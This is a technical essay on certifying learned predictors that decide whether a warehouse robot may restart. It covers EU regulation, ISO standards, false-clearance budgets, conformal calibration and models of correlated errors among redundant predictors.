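A machine with a learned safety function would originally have come under both the Machinery Regulation and the full high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", largely ended that overlap when it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

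According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, which reproduces the amendments, the legislators moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's annex, so most of the high-risk rules no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover, among other things, training data quality, human oversight, accuracy, logging and serious-incident reporting. The same source explains that, until machinery standards on AI exist, a manufacturer can use harmonised standards adopted under the AI Act to show that it meets the AI-related requirements.

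For about eighteen months from January 2027, notified bodies may therefore have to assess learned safety components against general machinery requirements, without the detailed AI requirements. The European Union's general requirements already make manufacturers of self-evolving systems enable recording of safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, but they contain no test for how often a predictor may clear an unsafe restart.

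### Standards for AI in safety functions

The main published document on the subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, from January 2024. It covers AI used inside a safety function, AI that controls equipment guarded by conventional safety functions, and AI used as a tool to develop safety functions. A restart predictor belongs to the first group. The document is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods but sets no requirements for products.

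The intended successor to the 2024 report, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and worked examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. According to the ISO/IEC project record, voting and comments on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, so that part was still at a fairly early stage of drafting. An assessor examining a learned predictor in late 2026 will probably have to rely on the older functional-safety standards, the 2024 report and a good deal of judgement.

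### What outside bodies have certified

Manufacturers have sold safety laser scanners rated at performance level d for years. A conventional scanner measures distances and checks whether anything is inside a configured zone, so the assessor has a definite function to examine. Certified robots are also common, and some manufacturers now advertise AI along with the certificate. Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announces a fast arm that works without a fence and slows down when its sensors detect something nearby. The Finnish certifier SGS Fimko approved the arm, with all safety features at level d. The company credits "Physical AI" but doesn't specify whether the certified functions use a learned model.

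The chipmaker NVIDIA offers a robot computer with a physically isolated safety processor that it calls "SIL 3 capable". The term means that the hardware can form part of a SIL 3 function. It doesn't cover the accuracy of a model running on the computer.

NVIDIA also describes an application that resembles a restart check, in which a learned judgement that nobody is present removes a safeguard. Cameras in a loading area feed a learned system that tracks people and an autonomous forklift. When the forklift is inside a trailer and the system finds no workers in the area, ordinary decision logic on the safety processor temporarily switches off the forklift's own protective sensing, which would otherwise keep stopping it. If a worker enters, the logic switches the sensing back on. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, has inspected this as a safety concept, a step that comes before certifying a finished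 product.

Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is also at an earlier step. NVIDIA's accredited laboratory is inspecting Agility's safety software and AI components before Agility seeks final certification elsewhere. *PROTECT*, a prototype from Fraunhofer IKS in Germany, uses both learned and conventional methods to detect people around a robot arm. Its developers call the safety of AI components "an open issue".

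None of these organisations describes a certified model that predicts whether a restart will cause harm. One may still exist, since manufacturers need not publish what an assessor examined. A designer who sees "certified" in a supplier's brochure should ask which function the certificate covers, and whether the assessor measured the model's errors or only approved the hardware and process around it.

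### When the claim lapses

A test result applies only to restarts like the ones in the test. Suppose the 3,000 cases all come from well-lit aisles, and 1% of the warehouse's unsafe restarts happen in a dark corner. Without evidence from that corner, the assessor has to allow that the predictor might clear every unsafe restart there. The overall upper bound is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the certified 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the certificate is not evidence that it is.

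The certificate therefore has to state the operating conditions in terms that the robot or its operator can check. NVIDIA's loading system has a monitor for blocked cameras and for unfamiliar inputs, such as dimmed lighting, and the system restores the forklift's own protection when the monitor raises an alert. Such a monitor helps only with departures from the operating conditions that it can detect, and it may not flag a new style of clothing on workers.

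An update also ends the claim, because the tested predictor is no longer the one in use. Retraining can fix one kind of error and introduce another, so the old 3,000 results don't carry over. Replacing the camera or compressing the images differently may also change the scores. Raising the threshold requires new evidence, but lowering it doesn't if the scores stay the same, because a lower threshold can only block more restarts and the old bound on false clearances still holds.

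The law partly reflects this. Under the European Union's type-examination route, a certificate lasts at most five years, and the manufacturer needs additional approval for any modification that may affect conformity. The rules are weaker when somebody else makes the change. A modification the manufacturer didn't plan is "substantial" only if it affects safety by adding or increasing a risk and requires certain new protective measures. A warehouse operator who retrains a predictor on local recordings could make it worse without clearly meeting that definition.

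### Three certificates and their joint errors

Suppose each of the three warehouse predictors has a sound certificate for a false-clearance rate of at most 1 in 1,000. The certificates don't show whether the predictors err on the same restarts, so for the three predictors combined they support only the same 1 in 1,000 bound that any one certificate supports.

Supporting a lower figure requires running all three predictors on the same labelled cases and recording each predictor's result on every case. If each assessor tested one predictor on its own collection of restarts, even better records could not show which errors coincide, because no restart went to all three. Under the 3/n rule, claiming from counts alone that all three predictors clear at most 1 in a million unsafe cases requires testing them on three million unsafe cases without all three clearing the same one. Joint tests still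 miss any danger that the shared cases leave out.

Under European Union rules, a notified body needs the manufacturer's agreement before it releases its evaluation report to a customer, so a buyer may struggle to get even the information that exists. Under the recitals to those rules, a machine should not need a new outside certification solely because it contains a safety component that has already passed one. The machine's manufacturer still has to assess how the components interact, including, for this check, the chance that all three predictors clear the same unsafe restart. A designer who buys from three suppliers should therefore require, as a condition of purchase, the training-data descriptions, the case-by-case test results and permission to run joint tests.

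## Choosing the threshold

The threshold is a point on the risk score scale, and the false-clearance rate is the share of unsafe restarts that score below it. That rate depends on how well the predictor tells unsafe restarts from safe ones, so a threshold of 0.10 does not mean that the check clears 10% of unsafe restarts. For example, a predictor that ignores its cameras and always returns 0.01 would be right on average in the warehouse, where 1 in 100 requests is unsafe, but with a threshold of 0.10 it would clear every unsafe restart.

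The tests of *LEASH* also show that the same threshold can give different results with different models. Its first gate lets a user's instruction through if a decision model gives it a safety score above 0.5 (here a high score means safe). The gate blocked about 52% of unsafe goals with a model called Jev, but only about 20% with OpenAI's Decisions API. A designer therefore has to start from the false-clearance rate the site can tolerate and then find the threshold that achieves it.

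### The false-clearance budget

The tolerable false-clearance rate follows from the tolerable rate of harm. A restart injures someone only if the robot requests it, it is unsafe, every predictor clears it, and the danger then turns into an injury. So

harm per hour = requests per hour × unsafe share × joint false-clearance rate × chance that an unsafe restart injures someone.

Suppose the warehouse tolerates one injury per million hours of a robot's operation. The robot makes two requests an hour, 1% of them are unsafe, and the designer cautiously assumes that every unsafe restart injures someone. Then

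0.000001 = 2 × 0.01 × budget × 1,

which gives a false-clearance budget of 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000. A single warehouse predictor, which clears 1 in 1,000 unsafe restarts, exceeds the budget twentyfold. Three of them would be far inside it if they erred independently, and still twenty times over if they always erred together.

Every input is an estimate, and an error in any of them changes the budget by the same factor. If only 1 in 10 unsafe restarts would injure someone, the budget rises to 5 in 10,000. If the unsafe share is 3% rather than 1%, the budget falls to a third. The unsafe share is the least reliable estimate, because a new site has no record of it and a busier floor can change it, so the designer should use a high estimate.

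The calculation can also go wrong if it leaves out repeated requests or the size of the fleet. If the software repeats a blocked request, an unsafe situation has several chances to be cleared. Ten attempts with unrelated errors raise its chance of clearance almost tenfold, so the designer should count every attempt as a request. Fifty robots running day and night, each causing one injury per million hours, would injure somebody about every 2.3 years. A manager who accepts the risk from one robot may not accept the risk from all fifty.

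### Weighing needless holds against harm

Another way to choose a threshold is to compare what the two errors cost. Let r be the probability that a restart does harm, L the cost of that harm, and c the cost of a needless hold. Restarting costs rL on average. Holding costs (1 − r)c on average, because a hold is needless only if the restart would have been safe. Restarting is the cheaper choice when

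rL < (1 − r)c,

and solving for r gives the threshold

t = c / (c + L).

If a needless hold costs 5 euros in lost time and the designer sets the cost of an injury at 5 million euros, the risk threshold is about one in a million.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies this reasoning to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. The robot can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 2 for asking about an unsafe one, 1 for asking about a clear one, and 0 for executing a clear one. When the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the penalty for executing is 18 higher than for asking if the instruction is unsafe, and 1 lower if it is clear. The robot should therefore execute only if the probability of "unsafe" is below 1/19, or about 5.3%. It refuses above 60% and asks in between. An operator can change the thresholds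 by changing the penalties, without retraining anything.

Derner describes the costs as a preference, not an estimate, and a restart check would need a far higher cost for an unsafe execution relative to a needless question. A limit of 5.3% would let the robot move when it had a 1 in 20 chance of hurting somebody. A limit of one in a million would require the cost of an unsafe execution to be about a million times the cost of a needless question.

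The cost rule's more basic weakness is that it puts no ceiling on injuries. If delays cost ten times as much in the weeks before Christmas, the threshold rises almost tenfold, and the robot can restart at a higher predicted risk to the same workers. I would treat the false-clearance budget as the limit and use the cost rule only to choose a stricter threshold where holds cost little.

### Why a tiny score is hard to trust

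The cost rule works only if the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that events forecast with probability p happen in about a fraction p of cases. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) give this definition in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, a paper on predicting whether camera-driven cars will stay safe. They warn that deep networks are often overconfident and lose their calibration when conditions change.

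Engineers usually measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins by score and comparing the average score in each bin with how often the event happened. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* by Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), a model predicts whether a robot arm's proposed motion will cause a collision. Adding a calibration term to the training cut this error from 0.14 to 0.04. The model's ability to rank collisions above harmless motions hardly changed, going from 0.87 to 0.88 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

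Temperature scaling, a common way to correct miscalibrated probabilities, also leaves a predictor's ranking of situations by risk unchanged. It divides the model's raw output by one fitted number before converting it to a probability. This can make a threshold of 0.10 correspond to a 10% risk, but a predictor that gives a worker's leg and an empty floor the same score will still score them the same.

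An error of 0.04 is large compared with the thresholds that a restart check needs. It is an average gap of four percentage points, which is 40,000 times a threshold of one in a million. By the 3/n rule, directly confirming that restarts with a predicted risk of one in a million cause harm no more often than that would take about three million such restarts without any harm.

Scores built from repeated answers hit a limit sooner. One of Derner's gates asks a language model ten times whether an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. Even if all ten answers are "clear", the gate must leave some probability for the other conditions, so it adds a small constant, ν, to the count for each. The estimated probability of "unsafe" after a unanimous vote is then

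ν / (10 + 4ν),

or about 4% when ν is 0.5. With Derner's costs, the gate executes on a unanimous vote only if ν is below 5/12. Derner fitted ν to labelled instructions for six model configurations, and in two of them it came out higher, so the gate never executed a clear instruction at all. Raise the cost of an unsafe execution from 20 to a million, and ν must be below about 0.00001. The fitted values ran from 0.063 to 0.562. Ten unanimous answers could never justify moving at that price.

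Predictors also lose their calibration when danger becomes more or less common, as the example of ordinary driving showed. In the simulations of Zhong and colleagues, about 12% of cases were positive. Evidence that justifies a score of 0.10 there justifies only about 0.008 in the warehouse, where danger is rarer.

### Calibrating on the highest score

Conformal calibration uses only the order of the scores to set a threshold, so the scores do not need to be probabilities.

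1. Collect n unsafe restarts that played no part in training and resemble the ones the robot will meet.
2. Put the predictors' scores on a common scale. One way is to replace each raw score with the share of a separate set of safe restarts that score lower. Fix this conversion before looking at the n unsafe cases.
3. Run all N predictors on every unsafe case and record only the highest score.
4. Sort these n highest scores from the lowest to the highest.
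5. Multiply the budget by n + 1 and round down to a whole number, k. The threshold is the k-th smallest score in the list.

On the robot, all the predictors clear a restart exactly when their highest score is below this threshold, so the unanimity rule is unchanged.

With a loose budget of 10% and 29 unsafe cases, k is 0.10 × (29 + 1) = 3. If the sorted list begins 0.04, 0.09, 0.13, 0.21, the threshold is the third value, 0.13.

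When a new unsafe restart arrives, its highest score joins the list, making 30 scores. If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 30 places. The check clears it only if it scores below 0.13, which puts it in one of the lowest three places. The chance of that is 3/30, or 10%. In general, the chance is at most k/(n + 1), which cannot exceed the budget. Ties don't raise the chance, because a score equal to the threshold blocks the restart.

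This argument does not assume that the predictors err independently. If all three miss a worker beneath the chassis, that case's highest score is low, so it lands near the start of the list and lowers the threshold. Shared errors in the calibration set therefore lead to false holds instead of injuries.

The method needs k to be at least 1, which takes 19,999 unsafe cases under the warehouse budget of 1 in 20,000. With fewer, k is zero and the method blocks every restart. With 20,000, the threshold is the lowest of the highest scores, so a single unusual case can set it. A harmless restart mislabelled as unsafe could push the threshold so low that the robot hardly moves. With 100,000 cases, k is 5 and the threshold is less sensitive to any one case, but one robot would take about 114 years to encounter even 20,000.

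Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) applied the method to robot warning systems in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* and showed that guaranteeing a miss rate of ε takes about 1/ε unsafe cases. They calibrated a single score, but their proof holds for any score, including the highest of several. In practice, they suggest using about 1.5/ε cases to limit needless warnings, which would mean 30 cases for a miss rate of 5% and 30,000 for the warehouse.

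Luo and colleagues' main experiment tested a warning system for drivers. A trajectory model predicted where nearby road users would go, and the score was a distance that treated anything ahead of the car as closer. They calibrated the system on 50 to 70 unsafe examples from one driving dataset and about 50 from another, and repeated each experiment on 100 random splits of the data. The average miss rate stayed within the bound, and on the first dataset the system gave needless warnings in well under 1% of safe situations.

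In a second experiment, on predicting whether a gripper would fail to pick up an object, a stricter target led to more needless warnings. At a target of 10%, the system missed 10% of the failures and gave needless warnings on 4% of good grasps. At 5%, which is still a thousand times looser than the warehouse budget, it missed 5% of the failures and gave needless warnings on 11% of good grasps.

### What the guarantee leaves out

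The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a designer might have drawn, so a particular set can do better or worse. With 19,999 independent cases and k = 1, the resulting threshold has about a 37% chance of exceeding the budget and about a 5% chance of exceeding it threefold. At a target of 6%, Luo and colleagues report a variance of 0.0014 between their random splits, a spread they regard as very low. This variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points, so one calibration could easily have ended up near 10%.

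A designer who wants 95% confidence in the particular threshold installed needs about 60,000 independent cases, again setting the threshold at the lowest of the cases' highest scores. The 3/n rule applies here too, because the threshold allows more unsafe restarts than the budget permits only if none of the n cases fell among the lowest-scoring 1 in 20,000 unsafe restarts.

The conformal method's advantage is smaller than it first appears. Luo and colleagues say that conventional guarantees need a number of cases proportional to 1/ε², which would be about 600 million for the warehouse. That figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that requires far more cases than necessary when errors are rare. An exact calculation reduces the number to 60,000, so accepting a guarantee that holds only on average reduces it by a further factor of three. The conformal method does require a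 weaker assumption. New cases may depend on one another, but each must be exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that every ordering of the new case and the calibration cases is equally likely.

That dependence matters to fleet operators because even if each unsafe restart has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting through, the failures may happen together, for example when forty robots meet the same badly lit pallet on the same night. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is less reassuring to a fleet operator than to a single driver.

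The guarantee no longer holds when new cases differ in kind from the calibration set. If the calibration set leaves out people against or beneath the robot, as the labels did in the earlier example, the joint false-clearance rate can again reach 2%, or 400 times the budget. The designer can leave out a kind of danger that the predictors never detect and stay within the budget only if it makes up fewer than 1 in 20,000 unsafe restarts. I doubt that anyone could show this for a working warehouse, and this seems to me the most serious objection to relying on the method alone.

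Zhong and colleagues concede that a new building, different lighting or another robot configuration invalidates the calibration. Luo and colleagues suggest collecting a new calibration set when that happens, which is reasonable when 50 cases are enough but much less so when the budget requires 20,000.

The ratio of unsafe to safe requests can change freely without doing damage, because the method uses only unsafe cases. Luo and colleagues found no qualitative difference when they deleted safe examples from their training set. A developer can therefore stage as many dangerous scenes as the laboratory allows.

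The mix of dangers within the set does matter. The designer can protect against an error in the mix by calibrating for each kind of danger separately and using the lowest resulting threshold. For example, half the warehouse budget could cover restarts with a person against or beneath the robot. These make up only 1 in 50 unsafe restarts, so the check is allowed to clear 1 in 800 of them, and calibrating to that rate takes about 800 cases. The other half covers all remaining dangers and takes about 39,200 cases. This doubles the total number of cases but gives the rare situation its own guarantee.

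### What separate thresholds cost

A designer could instead calibrate each predictor separately. If every predictor meets the false-clearance budget on its own, the check meets it too, since the joint false-clearance rate cannot exceed that of any one predictor. The drawback is that this method causes more false holds.

For a rough estimate of the difference, suppose each warehouse predictor's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for safe restarts and one for unsafe ones. The curves are just far enough apart to match the example, in which each predictor clears 1 in 1,000 unsafe restarts and blocks 2 in 100 safe ones. To clear only 1 in 20,000 unsafe restarts, a single predictor then needs a threshold so low that it blocks 10.5% of safe ones. Three such predictors block more, unless they all block the same safe restarts.

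One shortcut is to assume that the three predictors make errors independently. Each may then clear 3.7% of unsafe restarts, because all three together would clear about 5 in 100,000 (0.037 × 0.037 × 0.037). The table compares these two approaches with calibration on the highest score. It assumes unlimited calibration data. The correlation is between the predictors' scores within each group of restarts, not between their errors.

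| Correlation between scores | Each predictor meets the budget alone | Thresholds assume independent errors | One threshold on the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% of safe restarts held | 0.12% held, budget met | 0.12% held |
| 0.5 | 23% held | 0.11% held, 60 times over budget | 2.3% held |
| 1 | 10.5% held | 0.04% held, about 740 times over budget | 10.5% held |

At a correlation of 0.5, separate thresholds that each meet the budget would cause about 45 false holds in 100 hours, compared with four or five for one threshold on the highest score. The extra holds lower the joint false-clearance rate further, but the size of the reduction is unknown without joint tests. The shortcut causes few false holds but is dangerous whenever the predictors share errors. Calibrating on the highest score accounts for the actual correlation. If the three predictors are identical, it gives the same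 result as one predictor alone, so the designer can see from the false holds that the other two add nothing.

Calibrating on the highest score requires running all the predictors on the same unsafe cases, which suppliers may refuse to allow. If they do, the designer can set one predictor's threshold so that it meets the whole check's false-clearance limit by itself, and set the other two loosely so that they block a restart only when their scores indicate near-certain danger. The check then has a false-clearance rate that the designer can justify, with about as many false holds as one predictor would produce alone.

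### How systems set their limits in 2026

The simplest way to set a threshold is to choose a number by hand. *LEASH* uses 0.5 for the gates that review the task and each action, and 0.3 for the gate that reviews opening the gripper or pouring, but gives no derivation for either. An operation passes when its safety score is above the threshold, so the lower number is more lenient. With a score of 0.4, the robot could open its gripper or pour but could not carry out an ordinary action, even though it may be unable to undo the consequences of opening the gripper or pouring.

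With the whole system in place, the share of harmful runs fell from 11.2% to none in 276 simulated runs when GPT-6 Astra planned the robot's actions. With GPT-6 Luna, a weaker planner, it fell from 61.2% to 12.7%. On a physical arm, four of five planners caused no harm in 13 runs each, but with so few runs, the true rate of harm for each could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence.

These results are weak evidence about whether 0.5 and 0.3 are good limits. The planners also received a written safety policy, and the stronger ones refused the unsafe tasks that the first gate had let through. Actions that a gate blocked never ran, so nobody labelled them as safe or unsafe. The false-hold rate of the action and release gates is therefore unknown, and a designer cannot tell whether stricter limits would have caused more false holds.

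Derner at least derives the limits from stated costs. The full gate combines the ten-answer vote with the model's ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. Derner fitted this combination on 432 labelled household instructions and kept it fixed for the tests. These used three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. The gate executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any of the six configurations. For each configuration, the 95% upper bound on the rate of executing unsafe instructions is 2.1%, about 400 times the warehouse budget.

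Here too, caution meant carrying out fewer clear instructions. The gate executed only 72% of those in the household tests, against 92% when the model simply chose between executing, asking and refusing. A prompt that stated the penalties to the model was nearly as safe as the gate, with four unsafe executions across all six configurations, and the difference could be due to chance. The gate's average penalty on household instructions was about half that of this prompt (0.28 against 0.57), but Derner scored both with the same penalties that the gate minimises. Outside the household, the gate's average penalty was significantly lower in only four of twelve comparisons. The tests also covered only decisions on written instructions, without moving a robot.

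Zhong and colleagues come closest to the conformal procedure. They apply temperature scaling to the predicted collision probability and then set a conformal threshold, but they don't report the target miss rate. Their model missed 14% of collisions in simulation, which is 2,800 times the warehouse budget. That figure is hard to interpret because random scores missed 88% in the same comparison, even though they say they chose each method's threshold to catch 90% of collisions on validation data. Such a threshold should miss about 10%, even with random scores, unless the test data differ greatly from the validation data.

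Zhong and colleagues' closed-loop results are more useful to a designer. In 600 simulated episodes per configuration, the arm collided in 18% of episodes without any screening and in 9% when the learned score alone chose among motions. A conventional shield alone, which uses fixed rules to check the robot's swept path, joint limits and stopping distance, reduced the rate to 4%. Adding the learned score to the shield gave 3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhong and colleagues never let the learned score approve a motion that the shield rejects.

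A conventional safeguard in front of the predictors also makes the threshold easier to justify. Suppose the warehouse's laser scanner blocks 99 of every 100 unsafe requests before the predictors see them. The unsafe share falls from 1% to 0.01%, so the false-clearance budget rises to 5 in 1,000 and about 200 calibration cases are enough. All 200 must be unsafe requests that the scanner misses, because those are the only ones the predictors have to catch.

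## How much protection agreement adds

Calibrating on the highest score keeps the check within its budget however much the predictors' errors overlap, but it requires all the predictors and about 20,000 unsafe cases. Before calibrating, the designer has to decide how many predictors to buy and how different they should be. Both decisions depend on how much risk a second or third clearance removes.

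### One in a thousand or one in a billion

Each of the warehouse's three predictors clears 1 in 1,000 unsafe restarts. If they err independently, the joint false-clearance rate is the product of the three rates:

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001, or one in a billion.

The robot makes one unsafe request every 50 hours, so it would make a false clearance about once in 5.7 million years.

Without assuming independence, we can only guarantee that the joint rate is no higher than the rate of the best single predictor, here 1 in 1,000. This limit is a million times the rate under independence. The joint rate reaches it when the other two predictors clear every unsafe restart that the best one clears.

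The budget of 1 in 20,000 is much closer to the ceiling than to the figure for independent predictors. The predictors can therefore be far from independent and still meet the budget, provided that at most one in twenty of the unsafe restarts that any given predictor clears are also cleared by both of the others.

Adding a predictor cannot raise the joint false-clearance rate, because it can only block more restarts. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) make a similar point about reactor protection systems in which either of two programs can order a shutdown. Replacing one of two identical programs with a different one never makes the pair worse. By contrast, under majority voting, adding more programs can eventually increase the failure rate if some inputs defeat most of the programs that teams write.

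The ceiling also holds for any subset of the predictors. If joint tests show that two of the three meet the budget as a pair, the full check meets it whatever the third one does. A designer who can't get all three suppliers to cooperate could therefore test one pair. By the 3/n rule, that test needs about 60,000 unsafe cases, and the two predictors must not both clear any of them.

### What a correlation of 0.1 does to a pair

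For two predictors, a single number fills the gap between independence and the ceiling. Score each predictor 1 when it clears an unsafe restart and 0 when it blocks one. The correlation between these two scores is the coefficient phi, written φ. If the predictors' own false-clearance rates are p1 and p2, the joint rate is

p1p2 + φ √(p1(1 − p1) p2(1 − p2)).

The first term is the joint rate under independence. The second is the covariance, which is the difference between the true joint rate and the first term. Littlewood and colleagues derive the same sum of a product and a covariance for two programs whose behaviour is fully known. The equation is an identity, so it needs no assumption about why the predictors err.

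With both rates at 0.001 and φ = 0.1, the sum is

0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.000999 ≈ 0.000101.

A correlation of φ = 0.1, which many people would call weak, raises the chance that both predictors clear an unsafe restart from one in a million to about 1 in 10,000. When errors are rare, φ is close to the chance that the second predictor clears an unsafe restart that the first has already cleared. That chance is 0.1% under independence and about 10% at φ = 0.1. Two warehouse predictors meet the budget only if φ is below about 0.049.

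The φ coefficient can mislead when the two predictors have different error rates. Suppose one clears 1 in 1,000 unsafe restarts and the other clears 1 in 100, including every one that the first clears. The weaker predictor then adds no protection, yet φ is only about 0.31, because it can reach 1 only when the two rates are equal. The chance that the weaker predictor clears an unsafe restart that the stronger one has cleared is easier to interpret, and here it is 100%.

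The correlations between pairs also don't determine how often all three predictors will clear an unsafe restart. If every pair of warehouse predictors has φ = 0.1, each pair clears about 1 in 10,000 unsafe restarts. All three might clear the same 1 in 10,000, which is twice the budget, or each pair might clear different ones, so that no unsafe restart gets past all three. In their NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) question whether one correlation coefficient can describe errors whose overlap varies from input to input. To estimate the protection from more than two predictors, the designer needs some account of why their errors coincide.

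### The beta-factor model

The simplest account comes from hardware reliability. The beta-factor model assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures has a cause that disables all the channels at once, and that the rest are independent. For N predictors with the same error rate p, the joint rate is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ᴺ.

With β = 5%, the shared part is 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000, which uses up the whole budget. The independent part adds less than one in a billion for three predictors. Adding more predictors reduces only the independent part, so the joint rate stays at 5 in 100,000. In this model, agreement can improve on a single predictor by at most a factor of 1/β, which is 20 here.

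*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of such a floor from cryptography. Encryption software often has to check that a large number is prime. It repeats a randomised test that wrongly passes a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so after 64 rounds the theoretical chance of error is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹. But the same program runs every round. Gunn and colleagues assume that a single flipped bit in memory can make the program accept everything, and they estimate the chance of that flip within a month at about 2.6 in 10¹³. By the 21st round, the test's own error is below that figure, and the remaining 43 rounds reduce the total by less than half. Memory that detects and corrects flipped bits removes almost all of this risk, because it acts on the shared cause.

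β is not a fixed property of a design. Suppose the warehouse's developers retrain their predictors and remove half of the errors that the predictors don't share. Each predictor's rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,900, so all three certificates improve. The shared errors are still there, the joint rate is still 5 in 100,000, and β has risen from 5% to 9.5%. A designer who kept the old 5% and applied it to the new rates would claim an improvement that had not happened.

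Retraining a predictor could even make the check worse. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, retrained a neural network that detects attacks in network traffic. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test cases that it had previously got right. If a restart predictor's new errors fell on cases that the other predictors already missed, the joint miss rate would rise although the predictor had improved on average. Bloomfield and colleagues did not test for this, but their results do not rule it out.

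### Hard cases and the Eckhardt–Lee model

The beta-factor model covers only causes that defeat every channel and errors that only one channel makes. Many dangerous scenes fall between these two cases because they are hard enough that each predictor has a fair chance of missing them. Eckhardt and Lee showed that hard inputs are enough to make programs fail together, even if the teams that wrote them never communicated.

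They treat each program as a random draw from all the programs that teams might have written to the same specification. For each input x, the difficulty θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on it. Two programs drawn separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so for any given input they are independent. But nobody knows which input will come next. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

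E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average and Var the variance. The first term is the independent figure. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally hard. With N programs, the probability that all fail is the average of θᴺ.

For the restart check, the population is every predictor that the same sensors, training data and methods might have produced. If one predictor wrongly clears a restart, that is evidence that the restart is hard to judge, so the next predictor is more likely to wrongly clear it too.

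In all four cases in this table, each predictor has an average false-clearance rate of 1 in 1,000. The cases differ only in how the errors are concentrated.

| Share of unsafe restarts that are hard | Chance that a predictor clears a hard one | Two clear, per 10,000 unsafe | Three clear, per 10,000 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 50 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 1 in 500 | 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
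| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 10 | 10 |

The budget is 0.5 per 10,000 restarts. If the hard cases are the 1 in 50 restarts with a person against or beneath the robot, and each predictor misses 5% of them, two predictors just meet the budget and three meet it comfortably. If the hard cases are instead 1 in 500 restarts, and each predictor has an even chance of missing them, three predictors exceed the budget fivefold and the designer would need six. An individual predictor's certificate can't show which of these situations applies.

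Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they used distributions they thought plausible. In one, programs fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, and no input causes more than 10% of them to fail. A majority vote would need seventeen programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, whereas the independence assumption predicts five. If three programs must instead agree unanimously, the same distribution implies that all three fail together about 2.5 times in 10 million. This rate is some 30,000 times worse than independence predicts, but about 800 times better than that of a single program. A safety claim that falsely assumes independence can therefore be badly wrong even though the check is well worth having.

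The model describes an average over all the panels that could have been built. A particular panel of three may do better or worse than that average, and two programs drawn from the same population can even fail on entirely different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the level of dependence has to be measured.

### Predictors built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every team works in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. What is hard for method A may then be easy for method B. With difficulties θA and θB, the probability that both programs fail is

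E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance between the two methods' difficulties replaces the variance. It is large if the same inputs are hard for both methods, zero if the two difficulties are unrelated, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, describe the Eckhardt–Lee result as the worst case of this more general model. That comparison holds only if the programs are equally reliable on their own.

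Take the third row of the table again, where 1 in 500 unsafe restarts is hard and a predictor has an even chance of clearing it. Suppose now that one predictor works from camera images and the other from laser distances, and that each has its own 1 in 500 hard cases: dark clothing for one, perhaps, and a hand below the scanning plane for the other. If a tenth of the cases that are hard for the camera are also hard for the laser, both predictors clear

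0.0002 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00005,

or exactly the budget of 5 in 100,000. Two predictors with different weaknesses achieve what five with the same weaknesses would not.

The better partner for an existing predictor may therefore be the less accurate one. Suppose predictor A clears 1 in 1,000 unsafe restarts. Predictor B also clears 1 in 1,000 overall, but clears 30% of the unsafe restarts that A clears. Predictor C clears 1 in 200 overall, but only 4% of those that A clears. A and B jointly clear 3 in 10,000, six times the budget, while A and C jointly clear 4 in 100,000, which is within it. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that a very different program may be so unreliable that it still fails on too many of the other's hard inputs, in which case a second program built by the first method would have been the better choice.

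Littlewood and Miller also worked out how to divide a few methods among many channels. They considered a system of five channels, any one of which can trigger the safe action, with three methods available. All else equal, using two methods in two channels each and the third in one is better than using one method in three channels and the other two in one each. They found no such simple rule for two-out-of-three voting, where using different methods can even make the system worse than using a single method.

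In theory, a pair of predictors with negative covariance performs better than an independent pair, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. The restart check wouldn't gain much from it, because two independent warehouse predictors together already clear only one in a million, one-fiftieth of what the budget allows.

### A third, fourth and fifth predictor

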